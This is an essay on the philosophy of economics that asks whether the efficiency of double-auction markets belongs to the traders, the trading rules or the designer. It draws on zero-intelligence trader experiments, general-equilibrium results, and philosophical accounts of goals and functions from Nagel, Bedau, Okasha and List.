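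### Science from the roof down

The idea comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied artificial intelligence and the limits of human reasoning. *Markets as Artifacts* (Sunder, 2002) quotes his remark that a theory of a system's components "might indeed be simply irrelevant" to a theory of the system. Engineers built safe bridges before physicists understood elementary particles because they only needed to know how strong steel is, not why. Simon described science as a skyscraper built from the roof down, in which each level needs only a rough description of the one beneath.

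Sunder treats traders as the level beneath the market, and in his view, describing them as bidding at random but never at a loss is enough to predict allocative efficiency. His 2023 chapter compares this with birds' feathers. Many of their bright colours come from the way tiny fibres scatter light, so a feather turns brown or grey when crushed.

If Sunder is right, psychologists can show that people are poor at optimising without refuting the predictions that economists derive by assuming traders optimise. He recommends treating optimisation as biologists do, as a property of the whole structure. In one species of worm, the clusters of nerve cells could be ordered in about 40 million ways, and the actual order needs the least wiring, even though no worm calculated it.

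Simon's argument works only if the rough description is good enough, which depends on what you want to explain. Random bidding without losses predicts efficiency well in the 1993 markets but predicts prices badly, so a theory of prices needs some account of how people learn. Even the efficiency prediction depends heavily on the assumption that traders never trade at a loss.

### Rational people with disorderly demand

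According to Tubaro, Sunder claimed more broadly in a 2007 lecture that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for aggregate regularity. The random traders are the evidence that it is not necessary, and to argue that it is not sufficient, he relied on a 1970s theorem by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu.

A small economy shows the problem they found. Ann has 12 loaves of bread, and Ben has 12 pieces of cheese. Ann likes to eat two loaves with each piece of cheese, and Ben likes two pieces of cheese with each loaf. Neither has any use for bread or cheese in other proportions. Both are perfectly rational, and at any given price they choose the best meal they can afford:

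| Price of a loaf, in cheese | Loaves Ann wants | Loaves Ben wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 3 | 12.6 |

Total demand for bread rises when the price of bread rises. Ann owns all the bread, so a higher price makes her richer, and she wants to keep more of it. Ben cuts back, but by less than Ann's increase.

Demand equals the 12 loaves available at a price of 1, but the usual explanation of how markets reach that price fails. Economists often imagine an auctioneer who raises the price when people want more than there is, lowers it when they want less, and allows no trade until the two match. If the price starts at 2, he sees a shortage of bread and raises it further. If it starts at 0.5, he sees a surplus and lowers it. Either way the price moves away from the equilibrium. Sunder mentions a 1960 proof by Herbert Scarf that such an auctioneer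 can fail even in simple economies, and blames the failure on traders' strategic behaviour. But Ann and Ben take each price as given, so they aren't being strategic.

Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed how general this is. In an economy of rational consumers, total demand has to change without jumps as prices change. It can depend only on relative prices, and people have to pay for what they buy with what they sell. For nearly any pattern of total demand that meets those conditions, there is some group of rational consumers who would produce it. Assuming that everyone is rational therefore doesn't rule out an economy that behaves like Ann and Ben's. The proofs don't show that real economies behave this way, because they allow a free choice of the consumers' tastes and possessions.

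Sunder's inference combines results about two different properties of a market. The random traders show that people don't have to maximise for a double auction to be efficient. The theorem is about the shape of total demand, and it doesn't imply inefficiency. At a price of 1, Ann and Ben would reach a Pareto optimal allocation. Their problem also couldn't arise in Gode and Sunder's markets, where a buyer's value is a fixed sum of money that doesn't rise when she gets richer, so the demand curve slopes down by construction.

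The claim "not necessary" is true of maximising, but the ban on losing trades did matter, and critics count that ban as a form of rationality. Sunder had put the claim more cautiously in 2006, writing that optimisation "may be sufficient, but not necessary" for particular institutions to come close to equilibrium.

The example of Ann and Ben does support him in another way. If they ignore the auctioneer and swap a little bread for a little cheese whenever both would gain, they will end up at a Pareto optimum, as the random traders in the two-good economies did. So whether the same two people succeed depends on the procedure they use.

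### When can you ignore what people think?

The philosopher Andy Clark is best known for arguing that thinking can extend beyond the head, for example into the pencil and paper someone uses to do a sum. In 1997 he applied this idea to the random traders in his book *Being There* and in a chapter on economics. The chapter, *Economic Reason* (Clark 1997), argues that human reason depends heavily on external structures. Clark thinks that where policies and customs are strong and have survived competition, individuals become "interchangeable cogs in a larger machine". Standard economics would then work where it does because the situation imposes the preferences that economists assume, whatever the people in it are thinking.

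Clark was building on a 1994 paper by the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, quotes their view that rational-choice theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". The theory predicts the behaviour of firms better than that of shoppers, and of political parties better than that of voters. A firm that doesn't come close to maximising profit goes out of business, so you can guess its goals from its position without asking the manager. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk for a similar reason. Satz and Ferejohn accept that these people have beliefs and desires, but argue that many different sets of them would lead to the same behaviour, and that the environment eliminates those that wouldn't.

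It is easy to see why Clark liked the experiment, but it differs slightly from the case of the firm, in which competition makes each firm behave *as if* it were maximising. ZI-C traders don't behave like that, and no competitor drives them out for choosing bad prices. Order appears only in the market as a whole. The experiment therefore shows that a market can be efficient even when its traders don't appear to maximise, but it doesn't test whether competition makes firms appear to do so.

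Clark thought that markets constrain consumers less than firms. Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca (2019), in *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions*, think this asymmetry is misleading, since consumers also have to solve their problems within a budget. They also object that markets enable behaviour as well as constrain it. A firm can change its price to see how a rival reacts, and a shopper may haggle partly to build trust with a seller. These actions make sense only in a market, but the market's rules don't dictate them.

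This is a fair limit on Clark's explanation. A ZI-C trader can't test a rival's reaction, because its offers don't depend on how rivals react. People do use a double auction strategically, and the experiment shows only what the auction's structure can do when nobody does.

### The market as a computer

Economists who accept that people reason imperfectly usually build models of imperfect reasoners. In *Fecund, Cheap and Out of Control*, Mirowski and Somefun (2000) proposed treating the market as the computer instead, using Gode and Sunder's papers as their worked example. Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, developed the proposal in later work.

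The basic tool is the automaton, a machine defined by its possible states and the rules for moving from one to the next. A simple double auction can be modeled as one. Its state is the best bid and the best ask, say 4 and 6. If someone bids 5, the best bid becomes 5. If someone bids 6.50, the machine records a trade at 6 and erases both prices. You can describe the whole auction this way without saying who is bidding or why.

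This description makes Sunder's "embedded" intelligence less mysterious, because it shows that the auction compares prices, which no random trader does. But the comparison is only as useful as the bids the auction receives. The auction ranked the ZI-U traders' bids just as accurately, with no benefit, because those bids were meaningless.

Mirowski also wanted economists to study how market rules evolve. *Markets are more than Bits* (2007), a reply to one of his papers, described many of the ideas as inspiring, but said some were "difficult to motivate" and others needed refinement before they could support a research programme.

 

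*Steps toward an Ecology of Markets* (2025) describes economic sociologists converging on a similar view of markets as sets of rules.

### Can we divide the credit?

Ladley describes random traders as a way to measure the effect of the market mechanism and, from that, the effect of the traders' behaviour. If random traders score 90% and people score 95% under the same rules, 90 points seem to come from the rules and five from the people's behaviour. This subtraction works only if the traders' contribution doesn't depend on the rules.

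Take one buyer and one seller. Her value and his cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $12, and neither knows the other's number. If her bid is at least as high as his ask, they trade at the midpoint. We can vary two things:

- **The rules.** The traders get either a single round or as many rounds as they need.
- **The traders.** They are either ZI-C traders, which draw a new price each round, or calculating traders, who work out their most profitable price in advance and stick to it.

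Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed the calculating traders' problem in 1983. In the best-known solution, the buyer bids two thirds of her value plus $1, and the seller asks for two thirds of his cost plus $3. Neither can expect to do better by changing strategy alone. They trade only when her value exceeds his cost by at least $3. If her value is $9 and his cost is $6, they both name $7 and trade. If her value is $8, she bids $6.33, he still asks for $7, and they miss a gain of $2.

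Averaged over all possible values and costs, the shares of the possible surplus are:

| | One round | Unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random traders | 23% | 100% |
| Calculating traders | 84% | 84% |

Extra rounds add 77 points for the random traders and none for the calculating ones. Calculation adds 61 points when there is one round but subtracts 16 when there are many. The rules and the traders therefore interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other.

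How we divide the credit for the 61 points between the top left and the bottom right depends on which change we make first. If we change the traders first, calculation adds all 61 points and the extra rounds add nothing. If we change the rules first, the extra rounds add 77 points and calculation lowers the total by 16. Averaging the two orders gives about 38 points for the rounds and about 23 for calculation, but those numbers don't describe the effect of any change that someone could make to this market.

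The bottom right figure depends on the calculating traders never giving way. People probably would after a few failed rounds, though not too readily, because the other side has a reason to wait if it knows a trader will eventually give way. A program can hold firm more easily. Friedman (2006), in *Market Theories Evolve, And so Do Markets*, notes that specifying an agent's behaviour in advance lets its owner commit to a position.

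The example also shows that sensible profit-seeking can fail to produce efficiency, which the theorem about total demand could not show. Each trader does as well as possible given what the other does, but they still lose 16% of the surplus.

We can still assess credit for efficiency by asking what would happen if we changed one thing and kept the rest. In the 1993 markets, replacing ZI-C traders with business students barely changed efficiency in four cases and lowered it in the fifth. That answers the question for those rules, but it doesn't establish a fixed share of credit for intelligence that applies to other markets.

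### Unnecessary here, useful elsewhere

Sunder's conclusion is limited because random traders don't do as well as people in every double auction. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* reports that when such traders dealt in a series of connected markets, the allocations were significantly less efficient than in comparable experiments with people. A trader who buys in one market to sell in another needs some idea of the price in the second.

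Intelligence can also do harm, as the language models that held out for single cents suggest. Kaplan's program, an older example, won the 1990 Santa Fe tournament by letting others bargain first. As such programs became more common, both their profits and the market's efficiency fell sharply.

Friedman partly blames the rules. The tournament had traders name prices in one step and accept them in another, so a program could wait for others to reveal their prices and then act on them. Friedman conjectures that an ordinary continuous auction, which combines the steps, would disable this strategy and restore efficiency, but the tournament did not show this. If the conjecture is right, the strategy does harm only under a particular rule, much as firmness in the table above does harm only when there are several rounds.

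Even the ranking of trading rules may depend on who trades. In laboratory studies with people, the continuous double auction has usually been slightly more efficient than a call market (another name for a clearing house). Friedman attributes much of this to the pressure a continuous auction puts on people to reveal what they would accept. Programs could easily resist that pressure, so he thinks a call market, or even haggling in pairs, might work better for them.

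### Where did the rules come from?

Gode and Sunder had an answer to the suspicion that they had removed too much intelligence from the market. According to Tubaro, they wrote in 1997 that trading rules are an "institutional codification" of human thinking, refined over a long time, and that if the rules are smart, "the traders need not be". On this view, the random traders benefit from the intelligence of earlier traders, much as a child using a multiplication table benefits from whoever worked it out.

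Tubaro objects that this makes the rules seem fixed. People have to keep following and agreeing to them, and their behaviour can change them. So individual rationality and the rationality stored in institutions work at the same time and evolve together. She acknowledges that economists have done little work on how this happens.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that market rules evolve. Friedman observes that double auctions tended to displace call markets and pairwise bargaining as demand for trading grew, for example on the New York Stock Exchange in the 19th century. He warns that a market's popularity doesn't prove its quality, because buyers and sellers each go where the other already is.

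He also expects traders who kept losing deals to the waiting programs to leave for a continuous auction, where their deals would be harder to steal. A ZI-C trader can trade efficiently under good rules, but it would stay because it has no way to distinguish them from bad ones.

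## Is efficiency the goal of the traders, the rules or the designer?

A market can produce an efficient result without anyone aiming at one. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which has a goal, with a pendulum returning to rest, which doesn't. Both tend towards a particular state, so we can't tell from the result alone which has a goal.

Efficiency could be a goal of the traders, of the auction's rules or of whoever chose the rules. Four questions help to decide between them:

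1. Does it represent the total surplus, so that a change in the surplus would register in it somewhere?
2. Would it act to restore the surplus if the surplus fell?
3. Does changing it change the surplus?
4. Did it choose surplus as the standard of success?

Only the question about change is about what produces efficiency. The experiments have mostly answered it by showing that both the traders and the rules make a difference. The other questions are about whether a candidate aims at efficiency. A candidate doesn't have to pass all of them, since an employee can pursue a target that somebody else chose.

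### What do traders aim at?

A ZI-C buyer doesn't pursue efficiency. It uses only one fact about the market, the value of its next unit, and would still draw bids from the same range if the total surplus halved. It doesn't pursue its own profit either. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson for telling goals from habits. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, it is acting out of habit. A ZI-C trader would fail this test, because it would make the same bids if its profits were worthless. In contrast, paying Smith's students real money changed their prices.

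The students pursued their own profits, which can conflict with maximizing total surplus. Suppose the buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the sellers' costs are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, as in the example market. A buyer at 4 who wanted to maximize total surplus would not trade, but he can gain 0.50 by buying from the seller at 1 for 3.50, which lowers the largest possible total from 15 to 13.

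Still, the traders' values determine what counts as efficient. If the buyer at 4 finds a new use for the good and now values it at 12, the largest possible surplus rises from 15 to 21. The efficiency of the same three trades under the same rules falls from 100% to 71%. In the laboratory the experimenter assigns the values, but outside it they are the traders' own, so traders set the standard for efficiency even if none of them aims at it.

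If people turned down profitable trades because someone else valued the unit more, that would count against this account. Smith's students couldn't have done this deliberately, because they didn't know each other's values. An experimenter could test it by showing everyone the full list of values and seeing whether the buyer with a value of 4 turns down a profitable trade.

### Nagel's test and the marble in the bowl

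The best argument that a market's rules have a goal comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted to explain goals without appealing to minds. Okasha describes two signs that Nagel looked for in a system's behaviour. The first is plasticity, which means the system can reach the same end state from different starting points or along different paths. The second is persistence, which means it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state. A standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys and muscles change how much water they remove from the blood or release into it.

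The double auction looks plastic, since random traders came close to full efficiency under all five sets of values and costs in 1993.

It is less persistent. In the earlier case, the buyers at 4, 6 and 8 took the three cheapest units, and a later trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 7 made up only half the shortfall. If the buyer at 4 could then sell her unit to the seller at 7, who values it more, the total would return to 15. Nagel's argument therefore works best for markets that allow resale, and Gode and Sunder ruled resale out.

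A marble in a bowl passes both tests because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed up any side, yet hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Nagel himself saw that if everything that settles into an equilibrium had a goal, the word would apply to almost every process in nature.

He therefore added further conditions, and Bedau answers with a series of pendulums that meet them but still have no goal. If a system with a goal must depend on at least two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature meets the condition. If two independent forces must restore the system to its end state, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it does.

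The auction better fits another of Nagel's conditions, that the behavior depends on how the parts are put together and not just on the laws of nature. A Watt governor uses spinning arms to slow a steam engine when it runs too fast, and if you disconnect it, the engine can run at any speed. An auction's efficiency also depends on how its parts fit together, and it fell sharply when Gode and Sunder used a price ceiling to weaken price priority. But as Bedau points out, the marble meets this condition too, because it stops returning to the bottom if you shatter the bowl.

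Bedau thinks the marble lacks value. To have a goal, a system must behave in a way that benefits something with interests of its own. If people used a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady, the marble would have a function as part of a larger system that includes those people and their goals. A double auction is like the marble in use because it serves the traders' interests. It needs traders to continue, but that doesn't give it interests of its own. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a supply of water, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the whirlpool.

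The biologist Ernst Mayr had a different account, in which a process has a goal if an evolved program encodes its end point and guides it there. An electronic auction also runs on a program, though not an evolved one, and that program specifies only what to do when a bid reaches an ask. It does not refer to total surplus, so efficiency would not be the auction's goal on Mayr's account.

Mayr's account also applies only to processes, so it excludes a rulebook that nobody is using. As Okasha puts it, we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is.

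### Does it help to treat the market as an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing whether something is an agent by taking the "intentional stance" towards it, which means assuming that it has beliefs and goals and predicting its behaviour from them. As List explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an agent. That includes people but not volcanoes, which we can predict better with physics.

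We can predict what a double auction will do from its rules, without assuming that it has a goal. If its goal were to maximize surplus using only the prices that traders name, we would correctly expect it to serve the highest bid first. We would also expect it to collect several bids before letting anyone trade, because waiting makes it less likely that the wrong buyer gets the unit, but a continuous auction never waits. We could explain this by adding speed as a second goal, but we would be inferring that goal from the rules.

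Dennett's test still gives some support to the idea that a market has goals. "The market will find the buyers who value the good most" is a useful prediction for the 1993 markets, and Okasha reports that Dennett sees no sharp line between real goals and useful talk of goals. List's test is stricter. He thinks we are justified in treating a group as an agent if we can't explain its behaviour without doing so. Firms and states meet this test because social scientists rely on their goals to explain what they do. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't meet it, nor do villagers who cooperate to provide something for everyone, because the individual villagers are the agents.

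The double auction probably doesn't meet that standard either. Its rules are short, and together with a description of the traders they explain both its successes and its failures. It would meet the standard if treating the market as pursuing surplus predicted something that the rules and the traders' behaviour didn't.

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group Agency*, give three conditions that any agent has to meet:

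- It represents how things are.
- It has motivational states that specify how things should be.
- It can act on both, by intervening when things are not as they should be.

A double auction meets these conditions only in a very weak sense. It records the best bid and the best ask and executes a trade whenever a bid reaches an ask. We could therefore say that its goal is to leave no bid that reaches an ask. But that goal is different from maximizing total surplus. If a unit sells for 5.50, the auction's record is the same whether the buyer who values it at 10 bought it from the seller whose cost is 1, for a gain of 9, or the buyer who values it at 6 bought it from the seller whose cost is 5, for a gain of 1.

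The auction can also stop with surplus left, as it did when the calculating traders stuck to prices too far apart for a trade and no rule required them to do anything more.

Something can have a goal and fail to reach it, as when a salmon heads for a stream that has dried up. A goal would show in how the auction responds to failure, but nothing in a fixed rulebook responds. The rules stayed the same after the GPT-5.4 agents' worst round, and efficiency rose in the next round only because the agents traded differently.

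The AI mediator in the bargaining experiments comes much closer to having surplus as a goal. It knew both sides' values, had instructions to maximise the total gain, and would presumably have proposed something else if one side's values had changed. A market could include such a mediator. The company that runs an exchange could also change the rules in response to a problem, and it is the kind of group that List counts as an agent, but its goal is more likely to be its own profit.

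The forum post *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?* leaves its question open but says it matters in practice because an agent might try to evade or outsmart you. If a regulator imposes a price ceiling, a double auction applies it, so any attempt to get round the ceiling would have to come from the traders or the company that runs the exchange.

### What was the double auction for?

A tool can have a function without having a goal, so efficiency might still be the double auction's function. There are two main kinds of account of an artifact's function. On an intention-based account, the function is what the designer or users mean the artifact to do. On a selection-based account, it is the effect that explains why people kept and copied earlier versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose cooks have passed down a recipe in which salt preserves the meat, but they believe the salt is only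 for flavour. The salt's function is then flavour on the first account, but preservation on the second if the recipe survived because the meat kept longer.

The double auction is a good test case because exchanges were using it in the 19th century, long before economists judged it by the surplus it produced.

If a market's goal is whatever its users intend, it differs from user to user. Stockbrokers presumably wanted to trade quickly and at good prices. Smith wanted a procedure that favoured equilibrium, and Sunder first needed a market for teaching program trading. To show that efficiency was the original purpose, a historian would need evidence that the people who set up the early exchanges wanted goods to reach whoever valued them most.

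An explanation based on selection is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to have thought about surplus. Sunder suggests that double auctions may have evolved because of their "survival value to their users", which he equates with extracting as much surplus as possible.

Biology has a parallel in the freshwater plankton Okasha discusses, which change their depth over the day to keep the light around them constant. The philosopher Larry Wright thought this behaviour served to secure a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to serve to avoid predators. Either way, the plankton respond to light, but the behaviour survives because of something that goes along with light. Similarly, traders could respond to their own profits while exchanges survive because of the total surplus.

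Nobody on a real exchange can observe the surplus, so it can affect an exchange's survival only through something else, which may be a poor guide to it. Suppose an exchange charges 0.10 for every unit traded. In the example market, it earns 0.30 from the three efficient trades, but 0.50 from five trades if all ten people trade, which lowers efficiency to 33%. An exchange that depends on commissions may therefore survive because its trading volume is high, even if its efficiency is low.

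Traders' choices can also favour a less efficient market. If one market creates a surplus of 15, of which sellers get 12, and a rival creates only 12 but splits it evenly, buyers earn 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The buyers therefore move to the second market, and the sellers have to follow.

Okasha raises another problem with naming a single function. If one effect leads to another, and the second helps a trait to survive, then the first helps it to survive too, so choosing one as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. A double auction might match traders well, which raises the surplus, which attracts more traders, which brings in more commissions. Any of these effects could be called the auction's function.

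An experimenter could test Sunder's suggestion by letting people choose between two auctions over many periods. If they regularly ended up in the busier or fairer auction when the other was more efficient, that would be evidence against his suggestion.

### The designer chooses the score

Gode and Sunder chose the rules of their 1993 markets, assigned the values and decided to measure efficiency. They could calculate the total surplus, which the traders couldn't, but they weren't trying to increase it. They cancelled old orders only to simplify the auction, and they thought their first high efficiency score was due to a software fault. LiCalzi and colleagues later found that the cancellations mattered a great deal to efficiency, so designers can also produce efficiency without aiming at it.

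LiCalzi and colleagues did aim for efficiency, since they were looking for rules that raised the surplus. In their case the answer to all four questions is yes, at least within a simulation whose values they generated themselves.

Efficiency wasn't their only aim, however. They quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1964 that the main goal of securities regulation is "to protect the innocent (but avaricious) investor". This is why they also measured traders' protection, the share of equilibrium profits that traders receive. Here are the averages for markets of 1,000 ZI-C traders:

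| Chance of cancelling all orders after a trade | Efficiency | Traders' protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 46% |
| 20% | at least 93% | 79% |
| 100% | 95% | 74% |

Cancelling every order after every trade does very well on efficiency but much worse on protection, which measures how traders share the profits. Protection can't be higher than efficiency, so some of that gap comes from the definitions, and how each measure ranks the rules is more informative. Among the cancellation probabilities that LiCalzi and colleagues tried, efficiency is highest at 85% and protection at 20%. Going from 20% to 100% raises efficiency by about two points at most and lowers protection by almost five. With only 40 traders, though, cancelling every time was best for both.

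A designer who wants efficiency on a real exchange can't calculate either column of the table, because both depend on private values. The exchange's records do show the gap between the best bid and the best ask, but a narrow gap doesn't necessarily mean the market is efficient. In these simulations, the gap was narrowest when the market never cancelled orders, which was also when efficiency was lowest.

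### Is "goal" only a way of describing things?

Perhaps it doesn't matter whose goal efficiency is, because calling something a goal is only an observer's way of describing it. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* offers some support for this view, recalling Nagel's point that we can describe even classical mechanics in terms of goals, by using principles on which some quantity is maximized or minimized. For example, we could say that a marble seeks the lowest point it can reach.

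In the example market, the largest surplus possible with one, two, three, four or five trades is 9, 14, 15, 12 or 5, respectively. The traders' values and costs determine these figures, so the peak at three trades would exist even if nobody traded. We could still describe the market in the same way, as seeking the peak, because supply and demand also cross at three trades.

Okasha takes a similar view seriously in biology. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Experiments suggest that the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision rather than planning its route. Gode and Sunder used random traders to show that an efficient market result likewise doesn't require traders who plan for it.

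Bedau objects to making goals depend on an observer's interest, because there are probably species that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals. This objection matters little for markets, which wouldn't exist without people. His more relevant objection is that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. Similarly, an economist's interest in surplus doesn't make surplus the market's goal.

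The observer's view seems right about the double auction, since saying that the auction seeks efficiency adds nothing to a description of its rules and traders. The view is less convincing for the AI mediator or LiCalzi and colleagues. Okasha thinks the most promising sign of a real goal is an inner representation of the end state that helps to cause the behaviour. If someone told the mediator to maximise the seller's gain instead, it would presumably propose different trades. LiCalzi and colleagues would have recommended different rules if they had cared only about narrowing the gap between bids and asks. The double auction contains no such goal to change, so people who want it to serve a different purpose have to rewrite its rules.
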